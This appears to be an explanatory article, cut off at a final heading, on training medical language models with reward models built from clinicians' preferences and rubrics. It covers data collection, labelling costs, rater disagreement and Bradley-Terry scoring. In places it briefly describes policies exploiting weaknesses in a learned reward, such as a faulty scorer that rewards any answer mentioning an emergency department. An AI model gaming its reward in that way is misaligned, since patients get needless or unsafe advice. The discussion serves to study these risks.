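# Learning reward models from clinicians' preferences to train medical language models, and the safety risks

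## What a reward model is, and why clinicians are asked to shape it

A reward model is a program that takes a question and an answer and predicts, as a number, how a human judge would rate the answer. Developers use reward models to train language models. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In principle, anyone who can tell a good answer from a bad one can be a judge. For medical answers, that mostly means doctors and other clinicians, and developers now ask them for such judgements in large numbers.

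### One question, two answers

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her 74-year-old father needs medical attention. He slipped this morning and hit his head on the kitchen counter, and he takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. He has a mild headache and insists he is fine.

The language model writes two answers. Answer A is warm and fairly long. It reassures her that most bumps on the head are harmless, lists some warning signs (vomiting, confusion, growing drowsiness) and suggests watching him overnight. Answer B is three sentences long. It says that warfarin makes a bleed inside the skull more likely, and that such a bleed can take hours to show. It advises that he go to an emergency department today even though he feels well, and that she call an ambulance if he becomes drowsy or confused or starts vomiting.

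A clinician reads both and picks B. The record of that choice, called a preference pair, contains the question, the two answers, and which one the clinician picked. A single pair is nearly useless, but developers can fit a reward model to thousands of them covering many different questions. They adjust the model until the answers clinicians picked tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. If the fitting goes well, the model will also give sensible scores to answers no clinician has read, such as advice for a patient who falls while taking a different blood thinner.

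The next step is to train the language model itself, which is now called the policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the next action, which here is the next piece of text. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy slightly towards higher-scoring answers. If all goes well, repeating this cycle leads the policy to write more answers like B.

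Clinicians don't have to take part in this last step, which is the reason for building a reward model. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, pointed out that a system in training may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far too much for people to score by hand. They instead collected a modest number of human judgements, fitted a reward to them, and used it to train the system. In their experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did.

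Instead of choosing the better of two answers, a clinician can write a rubric, which lists what an answer to a particular question should contain and gives points for each item. For the question about the father's fall, a doctor might give 10 points for sending him to hospital today, 5 for explaining why warfarin makes the fall more dangerous and 3 for listing the signs that call for an ambulance. The doctor might also take off 8 points for any suggestion that watching him at home is enough. Answer B would earn all 18 points, while Answer A would earn 3 and lose 8, for a total of −5.

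Developers usually have another language model, the AI judge, mark each answer against the list of criteria. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations with physician-written rubrics, works this way. According to TechRound, each criterion is worth up to 10 points, bad advice loses points, and the grader runs on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A rubric with an AI judge counts as a reward model, as does a scorer fitted to preference pairs, because both turn an answer into a number that stands in for a clinician's opinion.

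Some methods use no separate scorer. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes several medical systems whose developers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy directly from the preference pairs. The clinicians' choices matter just as much in DPO, but it doesn't turn them into a score that anyone can inspect.

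### Why an answer key is not enough

A lot of the training for medical language models doesn't need clinicians to score answers. A multiple-choice exam question has a correct answer that a few lines of code can check. Ren and colleagues cite AlphaMed, which learned medically meaningful reasoning from simple rule-based rewards on multiple-choice clinical questions, without a learned reward model.

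But people do not ask chatbots multiple-choice questions. Ren and colleagues conclude that success on exams does not reliably carry over to practice. Using MR-Bench, a test they built from hospital data, they found a pronounced gap between models' exam results and their accuracy on real clinical decisions.

A clinical guideline could settle whether the father in the warfarin question goes to hospital, but not how alarmed the answer should sound, whether asking first if he blacked out is worth the delay, or what to advise if the nearest scanner is three hours away. Karan Singhal, who leads health AI at OpenAI, made much the same point in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Universal Medical Intelligence*: "do no harm" is an excellent principle, but it doesn't determine what a model should do in most situations. He also noted that erring on the side of caution has drawbacks. A chatbot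 that sends everyone to a doctor frightens people unnecessarily and fills waiting rooms with them. Somebody has to decide how cautious the chatbot should be in each case, and OpenAI relies on the judgment of hundreds of physicians instead of having a few researchers write the rules.

Without an answer key, two AI judges may score the same free-text answer differently, whereas two programs checking multiple-choice answers against a key will always agree. Ren and colleagues raise this concern about open-ended medical tests, where the score can depend on who or what does the judging.

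### Where the method came from

The 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues used Atari games and simulated robots, not medical or language tasks. Contractors read a task description of one or two sentences, then compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. For each pair, they chose the better clip, called it a tie, or declined to compare them, taking three to five seconds on average. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of this feedback, although nobody knew how to write a good reward for that movement by hand.

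Christiano and colleagues were already somewhat wary of the learned reward. They assumed a 10% chance that the person was answering at random, because people make mistakes even on easy comparisons. They also reported that collecting new comparisons during training stopped the system from exploiting weaknesses in the reward.

Their raters were deliberately non-experts, which was fine for backflips because anyone can see whether the robot landed on its feet. Answer A is kind and thorough, and every fact in it is true, so a lay rater could easily prefer it. But it misses the significance of the word "warfarin", and spotting that error takes medical training. This is the main reason to ask clinicians, and it is also why the work is slow and expensive. *ClinAlign* (2026), a paper on training medical models from clinicians' preferences, identifies the scarcity of clinician-written rubrics and the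 cost of clinicians' time as the main obstacles to doing this at scale.

OpenAI brought the method to instruction-following language models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper. Even then, automatic scores needed human checking. According to the paper's acknowledgements, Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin pointed out that the automatic scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, overstated the gains of the newly trained models.

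Medical versions followed within about a year and a half. In *Zhongjing*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) describe a Chinese medical chatbot with 13 billion parameters and claim to be pioneers of RLHF among Chinese medical models. Six annotators, all medical postgraduates or practising physicians, ranked 20,000 of the model's outputs. The model wrote four answers to each question, annotators ranked them independently, and an outside medical expert settled disagreements. Ranking four answers yields six preference pairs, so it is an efficient use of a doctor's time. Yang and colleagues fitted a reward model to the rankings, then used it to train the chatbot with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

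They also gave the annotators rules that rank nine qualities by importance. Accuracy, patient safety and medical ethics are at the top, clarity and a willingness to ask the patient questions are in the middle, and a warm tone is last. If two qualities conflict, the higher-ranked one takes priority. Under these rules, answer B clearly beats answer A, although B might be marked down slightly for style because the rules also forbid cold or overly brief replies.

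Ranking four wrong answers still puts one of them first. One of their fixes was to have people rewrite the model's answers as an admission that it did not know when none of them was correct. This was meant to make the model better at recognising its limits.

Yang and colleagues report that the RLHF stage improved safety and instruction-following. However, the finished model was graded, by either GPT-4 or human experts, on the same nine qualities that had guided the rankings. Better grades therefore show that training moved the model towards those criteria, but not whether they were the right criteria. Other developers did not rely on doctors for feedback. According to Yang and colleagues, the developers of HuatuoGPT, a rival Chinese medical model, had used ChatGPT instead, so using AI feedback in place of clinicians' feedback is about as old in this field as asking clinicians.

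### What OpenAI has disclosed about its physicians

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), published on 7 January, reports that more than 260 physicians, who between them had practised in 60 countries, gave feedback on model outputs over 600,000 times in two years, across 30 areas of focus. That is thirty times the size of the Zhongjing effort, and an average of about 2,300 reviews per physician, or roughly three a day. The announcement also reports that over 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health or wellness each week.

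When OpenAI (2026) launched its products for hospitals a day later, it described the same work as more than 600,000 outputs reviewed. Giving feedback 600,000 times is different from reviewing 600,000 outputs if several physicians look at the same output, and OpenAI does not explain which it means. By late April the company claimed more than 700,000 reviewed responses (Optometry Times, 2026), and in August OpenAI Academy's *How Dr. Rebecca Soskin Hicks is helping patients navigate care between visits* (2026) still gave that figure.

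These reviews seem to be used both to train the models and to test them, though OpenAI's descriptions vary. In its January announcement for hospitals, OpenAI said the feedback had "directly informed model training", along with safety measures and product changes. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), published in June, emphasizes measurement. It describes turning the feedback into rubrics and evaluation criteria, which researchers use to see where the models are improving. Singhal was more specific in his interview with The Cognitive Revolution. He described a large group of physicians who compare model outputs and look for failures, and a smaller group of close advisers who turn the larger group's views into "evals and model training data". In a June interview with Business Insider, reported by Mint, he also said the GPT-5 family was OpenAI's first to have a stronger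 emphasis on health throughout its training.

None of these statements specifies what share of the reviews enters training, or in what form. "Informed" could mean that a physician's comparison feeds a reward model directly, or equally that a researcher reads a batch of complaints and changes a dataset. The difference matters a great deal for working out how such a model might go wrong, but outsiders can't tell which happened.

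A company spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review in January that many of the 260 physicians had also taken part in HealthBench. Singhal mentioned one skill that OpenAI both trains for and measures with HealthBench, which is matching the level of detail to a lay or professional reader. If the same group of doctors shaped both the model and the benchmark, a high score partly reflects a shared idea of what a good answer looks like, even if no test questions leaked into training. Zhongjing had the same weakness on a much smaller scale.

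### The reward, the clinician and the patient

A model can earn a high reward for answers that doctors don't approve of, and doctors can approve of answers that aren't good for patients. Both problems are easy to overlook, and the example of the man who hit his head shows how each can happen.

The clinician who picked B spent perhaps a minute comparing two answers. She did not examine the father or find out what happened to him, so her choice was an expert guess about which answer would serve the family better. It was a good guess, but another doctor might have chosen differently, especially if the answers had been closer in quality.

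The reward model has even less information, only the text and a record of choices like hers. It might learn the right pattern, that a head injury in someone on a blood thinner needs a hospital visit, or it might learn that answers containing the words "emergency department" tend to win. Both reward models would score B higher on the warfarin question, so nobody could tell them apart from that question. But when someone asks about a stubbed toe, the faulty one gives its top score to an answer that sends them to hospital.

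How much an answer helps the father depends on whether his daughter understood it, whether she acted on it, and what the scan found, none of which a preference pair records. Even a perfect record of outcomes would need careful reading, because if the scan was clear, he lost a day in a waiting room and B was still the right advice. This information also has no obvious way back into training, since OpenAI does not use conversations in ChatGPT Health to train its foundation models. That policy sensibly protects patients' privacy, but it makes training rely more on physicians' opinions.

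In June OpenAI reported that a panel of physicians had rated its model's answers above answers written by other physicians. This result measures clinicians' judgement of the answers, not their effect on patients. A study with Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, looked at care during patient visits. OpenAI Academy reports that across 39,849 visits, diagnostic errors fell by 16% and treatment errors by 13% when clinicians had the help of an AI copilot. These figures count errors in care, although Singhal described them as an improvement in "diagnosis and treatment outcomes". A patient can recover despite an error or do badly without one. The study also compared care with and without the copilot, so it does not show how much of the benefit, if any, came from the physicians' reviews.

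## Collecting judgements from clinicians

A developer chose the question and the two answers shown to the clinician who preferred Answer B, decided how she could express her opinion, and later combined it with other doctors' opinions. These decisions limit what a reward model can learn, and developers make most of them before any doctor starts judging answers.

### Choosing the questions and answers

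Developers generally want questions that people actually ask. *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese medical model at Alibaba, for which developers sampled tens of thousands of prompts from the logs of an online service. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where clinicians type in their own questions and compare the answers of two chatbots. Only about a third of those questions asked for the kind of medical knowledge that exams test. Another third concerned treatment, and about a fifth described a case. Around 20% of the conversations ran to several turns.

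Both sources have gaps. Service logs contain only questions from people who already use the service, and MedArena asks users to leave out protected patient information, so its questions should not include real patient charts.

The answers matter as much as the questions, because a reward model learns very little from a choice between two nearly identical answers. Li and colleagues used several models to write the candidates, to help the reward model handle unfamiliar answers. *Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) took all its candidates from the model being trained, LLaMA-Clinic, which turns a conversation between doctor and patient into a clinic note. Three doctors picked the best and worst of three drafts, so the labels concerned mistakes that this model was making at the time.

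Clinicians' labels go out of date as the model changes, so each round of training needs a new batch. Wang and colleagues stopped after two rounds because labelling by physicians took so long. It was the most time-consuming step in building their model.

### Choosing the clinicians

MedArena is open only to clinicians. US clinicians sign in through Doximity, a professional network that checks their licences, or give a national provider number that the site verifies. Clinicians elsewhere must also supply credentials, but nobody checks them. By November 2025, 357 users from 106 subspecialties had submitted a preference, and 62% of them had at least five years of licensed experience.

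A licence is a fairly low bar for the warfarin question, since a licensed dermatologist may not have managed a patient on warfarin for fifteen years. Some teams match raters to the task more closely. For *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) recruited nurse practitioners with hospital medicine experience to judge summaries of hospital stays. Wang and colleagues used internal medicine physicians for outpatient notes, and warned that the note format these doctors agreed on might not suit other specialists, such as orthopaedic surgeons.

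Close matching shrinks the pool of raters and slows the work, so researchers may want to save clinicians for the questions that need them. Li and colleagues treat factual accuracy as expensive to label and helpfulness as fairly straightforward, since it is close to ordinary intuition. They don't specify whether clinicians labelled helpfulness. If they did not, an answer like A could easily have been rated more helpful.

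### Choosing what to ask for

Developers have five main ways to collect a clinician's opinion. Applied to the father's fall, they would produce quite different records.

| Method | What the clinician might record | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | B is better than A | Why B won, and whether it is good enough |
| Numerical rating | For safety, A gets 2 out of 5 and B gets 5 | What would raise A's score |
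| Written criteria | 10 points for sending him to hospital today | Anything the clinician did not think to list |
| Correction to a draft | A, with "watch him overnight" replaced by "go to an emergency department today" | Whether a smaller change would have been enough |
| Feedback in use | The change a nurse makes to A before sending it to the family | What the nurse knew that the model did not |

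Pairwise choice is the quickest way to collect clinicians' judgements. MedArena's users can prefer either answer, call a tie or reject both. If both answers are dangerous, rejecting both avoids recording either as the winner.

A preference alone doesn't show why a clinician chose one answer over another, though. MedArena has an optional box for reasons, which clinicians filled in for 153 of 1,571 preferences. About a third of those reasons concerned depth and detail, and only about a fifth concerned accuracy. This doesn't prove that doctors value detail over accuracy, because few gave reasons, and detail may be the main difference left when both answers are accurate. But the clinicians were asking their own questions, presumably often because they didn't know the answers, which would make confidently stated errors harder for them to spot.

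Numerical ratings can measure different qualities separately. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) uses a form with separate five-point scales for how well a clinician draws out the main complaint, the medication history and so on, with a "cannot rate" option. In the final test of LLaMA-Clinic, three physicians scored notes from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness and readiness for real use. The model's notes scored higher than physicians' notes on readiness but slightly lower on accuracy, a trade-off that a pairwise choice would not have shown. Wang and colleagues suggest that doctors may forgive small errors in a note that needs less editing.

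Doctors use rating scales differently, so one may give a 3 where another would give a 4. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes this subjectivity as a limit on reproducibility. It cites work by Mallinar and colleagues, who broke broad rating scales into yes-or-no criteria and found that raters agreed more.

### Writing criteria for HealthBench

HealthBench, the largest well-known example of the yes-or-no approach, has 48,562 criteria written by physicians. A grader records only whether an answer meets each criterion (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025).

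Physicians wrote most of the criteria each for a single conversation, but another 34, the consensus criteria, apply across many. One of these covers referring people to emergency care, which would suit the father's case. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which put HealthBench questions to Google's AI search summaries, shows the usual mix of the two types. For 3,474 conversations, it counted 35,028 case-specific criteria and 6,152 uses of consensus criteria, or about ten and two per conversation. Roughly 30% of the total described content that an answer should avoid.

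A case-specific criterion can mention a particular drug, such as warfarin, but it may also reflect the habits of the doctor who wrote it. Consensus criteria are less likely to reflect one doctor's habits, but they are too general to cover particular drugs. HealthBench also has much more evidence on how physicians apply the consensus criteria. Its published file for checking graders contains 29,511 model responses that physicians marked against these criteria, with 60,896 grades, so usually about two physicians marked the same thing. Comparing their grades can show where doctors interpret a criterion differently.

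*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, mixes shared and case-specific criteria according to difficulty. Simple cases rely more on shared criteria, drawn from a bank of 73 based on expert interviews and earlier research. Complex cases include more criteria that physicians write for the particular case, taking local practice and guidelines into account.

### Learning from corrections

A correction shows what is wrong with an answer and what should replace it. Wang and colleagues asked their doctors to make small corrections to the draft they preferred, such as fixing a wrong fact. *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (2023) uses both the original and edited summaries in training, making the edited text more likely and the discarded text less likely. In one of its examples, the machine-generated summary describes a patient who takes aspirin every day, and the edited version describes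 a patient who doesn't want to take it.

Corrections are even more attractive when clinicians already make them in their routine work. Many doctors now use software that listens to an appointment and drafts the note, and they have to check the draft before signing it. Any changes they make can be collected as corrections without giving them extra work.

Jeong and colleagues found a serious problem with this source. They analysed 30,000 appointments from 2023 to 2026 in which clinicians had used such software, and estimated that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one addition or change that the model's inputs did not support. These edits were not necessarily wrong. A doctor might add a blood result that arrived after the appointment and so was not in the inputs. But a model trained to produce the edited note from the original inputs learns to include blood results that those inputs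 do not contain.

Real edits of this kind aren't public, so Jeong and colleagues tested the danger on partly artificial ones. Three small language models drafted summaries of hospital stays, and GPT-5.5 edited the drafts to match summaries written by clinicians. Training on all the edits made the models' summaries more like the clinicians' but less faithful to the patients' records. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten admissions and judged the untrained model's summary better supported by the records in eight. When the researchers removed the unsupported edits before training, the trained model did at least as well as the untrained one in nine.

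Ten admissions is a small sample, and the filter is far from perfect. In the main check, GPT-5.5 agreed with clinicians in 117 of 150 cases on whether the records supported an edit. It was much worse at separating general improvements from a doctor's personal style, agreeing with the experts on only 13 of 25 edits. Still, it is quite believable that free feedback needs expensive sorting before anyone trains on it.

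### ClinAlign, step by step

The *ClinAlign* team, most of whom work at the Chinese company Ant Group, combined pairwise choices with written criteria. They began with 103,575 questions from public collections of chatbot conversations, each with a pair of answers. They used GPT-5.1 to keep only questions that required clinical or biomedical knowledge to answer responsibly, which left 7,034, about one in fifteen. Some non-medical requests probably got through, since the team's later list of task types includes a category for them.

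The collections already recorded which answer ordinary users preferred. The team replaced those labels because physicians agreed with each other more than with the users. Three physicians independently judged each pair, and the majority decided the winner.

GPT-5.1 then drafted between 7 and 20 criteria for each question. It was given the question, both answers and the physicians' preference, and was told to write the criteria in "positive, additive form". HealthBench's physicians could deduct points for dangerous advice, whereas in this scheme such advice affects the score only if a criterion awards points for avoiding it, such as "does not suggest that watching him at home is enough".

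One physician reviewed each draft, flagging wrong or vague criteria and anything missing. A second physician audited the changes. If the two disagreed, the draft went through another round. They agreed on 75.3% of the criteria sets in the first round, 15.4% in the second and 9.3% in the third, an average of 1.34 rounds. GPT-5.1 then rewrote the approved criteria in a standard format. The paper does not report that physicians checked the rewritten criteria, so an error introduced at that step could have gone unnoticed.

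To get more use from the physicians' work, the team next sorted the criteria by the urgency of the question, the kind of uncertainty, the user's expertise and the type of task. Within each category, GPT-5.1 summarised clusters of similar criteria, at a ratio of roughly sixty to one, and physicians edited the results into 119 reusable principles. Under one principle, a model faced with a serious question that can't be settled without an examination should say so, avoid a firm diagnosis and suggest a low-risk next step.

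Given a new question, GPT-5.1 looks up the matching principles and turns them into specific criteria. The team did this for 16,872 more questions with no physician reading the results, and a small model trained with this method did about as well as one trained with the physicians' own criteria. Compression on this scale probably loses the rare points first. For example, it may keep "Ask about medicines that raise the risk" but lose the fact that a bleed on warfarin can take hours to show.

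### Less than a minute per reading

The team reports that the physicians worked 632.2 hours at $24 an hour, for a total of $15,172.80. That is about 5.4 minutes and $2.16 for each of the 7,034 examples.

The 5.4 minutes per example cover three physicians reading the question and both answers, then a reviewer and an auditor each working through the criteria an average of 1.34 times. That is about 5.7 readings per example, or 57 seconds each if no time is spent on the 119 principles.

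On MedArena, the median length of chatbot answers was 4,386 characters for preferred answers and 3,804 for the others, so a typical pair comes to perhaps 1,300 words. A doctor reading 250 words a minute would need about five minutes to read it once. The pairs in ClinAlign may well be shorter, but at that speed a doctor could read only about 240 words in 57 seconds, including the question and both answers.

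The hours may leave out the initial labelling, since the paper says only that they cover "these activities". If so, each review or audit took about two minutes, which is still quick for checking up to twenty medical criteria against a question. The nurse practitioners who checked the artificial edits for Jeong and colleagues needed 22.5 hours for 75 judgements, or 18 minutes each. They were reading long hospital summaries, so the times aren't directly comparable, but the gap is nearly twentyfold. At 18 minutes per reading, ClinAlign would have cost about $290,000.

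So either the hours are incomplete or many of the readings were very fast. A physician reading quickly can often tell that one answer is worse than another, but can easily miss that a list of fifteen sensible criteria never mentions a drug interaction. Until the team publishes timings for each step, "physician-verified" is best read as meaning that two physicians saw the criteria and raised no further objection. The figure of $2.16 per example is not a sound basis for other developers' budgets if they want careful review.

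### Starting from a machine's draft

Speed also worsens what psychologists call anchoring. People who revise a draft tend to stay close to it, even when they would have written something quite different on a blank page.

ClinAlign's drafts are especially likely to cause it because GPT-5.1 is shown which answer won. Its criteria may simply describe that answer. If B won the warfarin comparison without including a question about whether the father blacked out, the draft will probably omit that question too. The reviewing physician then has to notice that the question is missing from both the answer and the draft.

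The high rate of agreement in the first round could mean that the drafts were good or that the reviewers deferred to them. The physicians did add a task type, guidance around surgery and other procedures, that the machine's early groupings had underrepresented, and training on their edited criteria gave better results on most tests than training on the raw drafts. But none of this shows how much they missed. A developer could find out by asking some physicians to write criteria before seeing the draft, or by planting errors in a few drafts and counting how many the reviewers catch.

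Other teams have used machine drafts with different safeguards. For *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark built from online consultations in China, a language model drafts criteria from the original doctor's reply. Physicians then revise them until nobody has further comments, and remove or rewrite criteria that are too closely tied to that doctor's answer. This directly addresses anchoring to the doctor's answer, although the physicians still start from the model's draft. In *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), three experts vote independently to keep or delete each criterion, and a criterion stays if at least two vote to keep it. Voting makes it easy to remove a bad criterion, but adding a missing one depends on an expert writing a comment.

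### Hiding the source and asking for reasons

A rater who knows that an answer came from a famous model, or from a colleague, may judge it differently. To guard against this in their final test, Wang and colleagues removed identifying details from the notes, standardised spacing and capital letters, labelled the notes 1, 2 and 3, and showed them in random order. They also had the notes rated by three physicians who had not provided any of the training labels. All three had co-written the paper, so they had an interest in the result, which made the blinding more important than usual.

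Randomising the order of the answers matters because, if the new model's answer always appears on the left, a rater's slight habit of favouring the left will look like approval of the new model. The ClinAlign paper doesn't report whether the order was random, or whether the physicians could see the models' names or the original users' choices. Even when the names are hidden, a regular user can often recognise a chatbot by its style.

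Asking clinicians for the reasons behind their preferences would help to separate dangerous answers from those that are merely less good. In *Learning safe behaviour via justified human preferences and hypothetical queries*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) added a yes-or-no warning to each preference. The preferred option gets a label of 1 if the rejected one is unsafe, and 0.75 if it is only less good. This led to significantly fewer unsafe actions during training than earlier preference-based methods.

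Their experiments used a simulated agent that had to cross an island without falling in the water, and a small mobile robot, so the result may not hold in medicine. They also assumed that the person always answers correctly, and set aside cases where people could reasonably disagree. Even so, giving a warning takes the rater one extra click, and it would record that Answer A lost because it was unsafe, not because it was too long. Most of MedArena's clinicians skipped the optional box, which suggests that requiring a click would yield far more reasons than inviting clinicians to write.

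### When clinicians disagree

Majority vote is simple, and with three raters choosing between two options it always produces a winner. It can also correct individual raters' mistakes. If three doctors each have an 80% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If each has a 60% chance, the majority is right only about 65% of the time. If all three learned the same outdated rule, voting won't correct the mistakes it causes.

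In ClinAlign, the physicians split two to one on about 45% of the pairs. For those roughly 3,150 questions, GPT-5.1 drafted criteria that supported the majority's choice, and neither its instructions nor the final label recorded that a third doctor had disagreed. Some dissenters were no doubt careless, but others may have been the only one of the three who knew the subject. For example, two surgeons could outvote a haematologist on a haematology question and produce the wrong label.

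Adjudication, in which someone examines the disagreement and decides, can catch such a case. The Zhongjing team sent disputed rankings to an outside medical expert. In ClinAlign, a second physician does something similar for the criteria, but not for the original choice of answer. Li and colleagues send samples back to human annotators when their reward model scores them wrongly or ambiguously. This focuses effort on hard cases, but it can miss those where the reward model is confidently wrong and nobody has checked.

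An adjudicator's decision still reflects one person's habits, and some disagreements have no right answer. Two good doctors could differ over whether the father should go to hospital by car now or wait an hour for his daughter to arrive. A developer who keeps all three labels, along with each doctor's specialty, can return to such a case later and see that the decision was split two to one, which the winning label alone would not show.

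## Turning the judgements into a reward

Developers turn clinicians' judgements into a reward either by fitting a model to preference pairs or by having an AI judge mark answers against a rubric. They have also combined the two methods, and in most combinations another language model does much of the judging.

### Fitting scores to choices

Reward models fitted to preference pairs nearly all use a formula that two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952. It gives each answer a positive number, its strength, and assumes that an answer's chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths:

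$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}$$

An answer with three times its rival's strength therefore wins three comparisons in four. Strengths have to stay positive, which is awkward in training, so developers write each one as the exponential of a reward, $s = e^{r}$, where $r$ can be any number. Substituting this and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$ gives

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

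The symbol σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Applying it to A's reward minus B's gives the probability that a doctor prefers A. Suppose a reward model gives 1 to Answer A, the reassuring reply about the father's fall, and 3 to Answer B, which sends him to hospital. The difference is −2, so the formula gives probabilities of about 12% for A and 88% for B.

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 101 and 103 would give the same prediction as 1 and 3. A reward of 3 therefore doesn't mean that an answer is good. Two dreadful answers can score 1 and 3 if doctors reliably find one of them less dreadful.

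To build the scorer, developers usually take a language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust it to reduce a loss, which measures how badly it predicted the doctors' choices. For a question $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

This comes to 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by 2, 0.69 if the two are level, and 2.13 if the preferred answer trails by 2. The less chance the model gave the preferred answer, the more that pair changes the model. Developers want this when the label is right, but a pair where a tired doctor clicked on A by mistake also has an outsized influence.

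### Two doctors against one

Some comparisons have no clear winner. Suppose three physicians compare two more answers about the father. Answer C tells him to take a taxi to hospital now, and Answer D tells him to wait an hour so that his daughter can drive him. Two physicians choose C and one chooses D.

If the reward model gives C a probability $p$ of winning, the probability of those three votes is $p \times p \times (1-p)$, which is largest when $p$ is two-thirds, or odds of two to one. In the Bradley–Terry model the odds are $e^{r_C-r_D}$, so the best-fitting difference in reward is ln 2, about 0.69.

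A soft label keeps the split. It records that C won two-thirds of the votes, and with $d$ for the difference in reward, the loss becomes

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\tfrac{2}{3}\ln\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{3}\ln\sigma(-d)$$

A hard label records only that C won, so the loss is the ordinary $-\ln\sigma(d)$. The two behave very differently as C pulls ahead:

| C's lead over D | Predicted chance that C wins | Loss with the hard label | Loss with the soft label |
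|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.69 | 67% | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.01 | 1.67 |

The soft-label loss is lowest when C's lead is 0.69. The hard-label loss keeps falling as the lead grows, so training on this pair alone would increase the lead without limit. In practice, other pairs limit it. Suppose there are thousands of similar questions, and each doctor has a two-thirds chance of choosing the "go now" answer. A majority of three doctors then chooses it 74% of the time, and a reward model fitted to the majority labels learns a lead of about 1.05, which is about 50% larger than the correct 0.69.

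In *ClinAlign*, about 85% of the individual physicians' votes went to the answer that won its pair, but the majority label is the same as if all of them had. The team had already collected the votes, so it could have used soft labels without gathering more data. Entering a pair three times, twice with C as the winner and once with D, has the same effect as the formula above.

Three votes are still a small sample. If 80% of all doctors would choose a particular answer, three doctors picked at random will all choose it about half the time, and the label will show no disagreement. Christiano and colleagues assume that one judgement in ten is random, which helps because it caps an answer's predicted chance of being preferred at 95%, however much higher its reward is.

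A more serious limitation is that the lead measures how many doctors prefer an answer, regardless of what is at stake. If every doctor prefers the version without a spelling mistake, its reward gets a very large lead. If only two doctors in three notice that an answer would leave a bleed untreated, the safer answer leads by 0.69. The safety warnings that Kazantzidis and colleagues added to preferences partly fix this. In Bradley–Terry terms, their label of 0.75 for a losing answer that is only less good corresponds to a lead of ln 3, about 1.1, while their label of 1 for an unsafe losing answer puts no upper limit on the lead. But one label can't record both how dangerous the losing answer is and how much the doctors disagreed about it.

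### Adding up a rubric

A rubric reward needs no fitting, only arithmetic. If $w_i$ is the weight of a criterion and $m_i$ is 1 when the AI judge finds that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the usual formula is

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, m_i}{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i}$$

The numerator adds up the marks, including any deductions. The denominator is the total of the positive weights, which is the most an answer could earn. Dividing by it puts questions with long and short rubrics on the same scale, with a maximum of 1.

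Suppose the policy writes Answer E to the question about the father's fall. It tells the daughter to take him to an emergency department today and lists the signs that call for an ambulance. It never explains why warfarin matters, and it ends by saying that watching him overnight is fine if he would rather stay at home.

| Criterion | Weight | Does Answer E meet it? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends him to hospital today | 10 | Yes | 10 |
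| Explains why warfarin makes the fall more dangerous | 5 | No | 0 |
| Lists the signs that call for an ambulance | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Suggests that watching him at home is enough | −8 | Yes | −8 |

The points add up to 5 and the positive weights to 18, so Answer E earns 5/18, or 0.28. On the same scale, Answer B earns 1 and Answer A earns −0.28. The judge has to mark the last criterion "yes" because the answer does the harmful thing. A judge that treats "yes" as praise will give the opposite mark on such criteria.

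Anyone can look at the table and see why E lost points, but marking each criterion separately takes much more computation. In ClinAlign's training, the policy wrote eight answers to each question, and each rubric had up to 20 criteria, so a single question could need 160 marks. The judge, Qwen3-32B, had 32 billion parameters, while the smaller of the two policies it helped train had only 4 billion. How often such a judge agrees with clinicians is a separate problem.

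The reward depends as much on the weight of each criterion as on the marks. The prompt that *ClinAlign* used to draft criteria requires a description of each one but not a weight. If every criterion counts equally, an answer earns no more for meeting "sends him to hospital today" than for clear wording.

ClinAlign also reports a rare measurement of how much the clinicians' editing added. The team trained the 4-billion-parameter model once on GPT-5.1's unedited draft criteria and once on the physicians' revisions. On HealthBench Hard, the benchmark's most difficult conversations, the model scored 5.2% before training, 21.2% with the drafts and 22.9% with the revisions. The drafts alone produced about nine-tenths of that gain, and about three-fifths of the gain on the full benchmark. On a separate test of medical safety and ethics, the model trained on the drafts did better, scoring 85.3 against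 81.7 for the model trained on the revisions.

This suggests that the line-by-line checking, which took up much of the physicians' time, changed the reward less than "physician-verified" implies. It doesn't show that the physicians were unnecessary, because their preferences had already shaped GPT-5.1's drafts and the team didn't test criteria written without them.

### Writing out the reasons first

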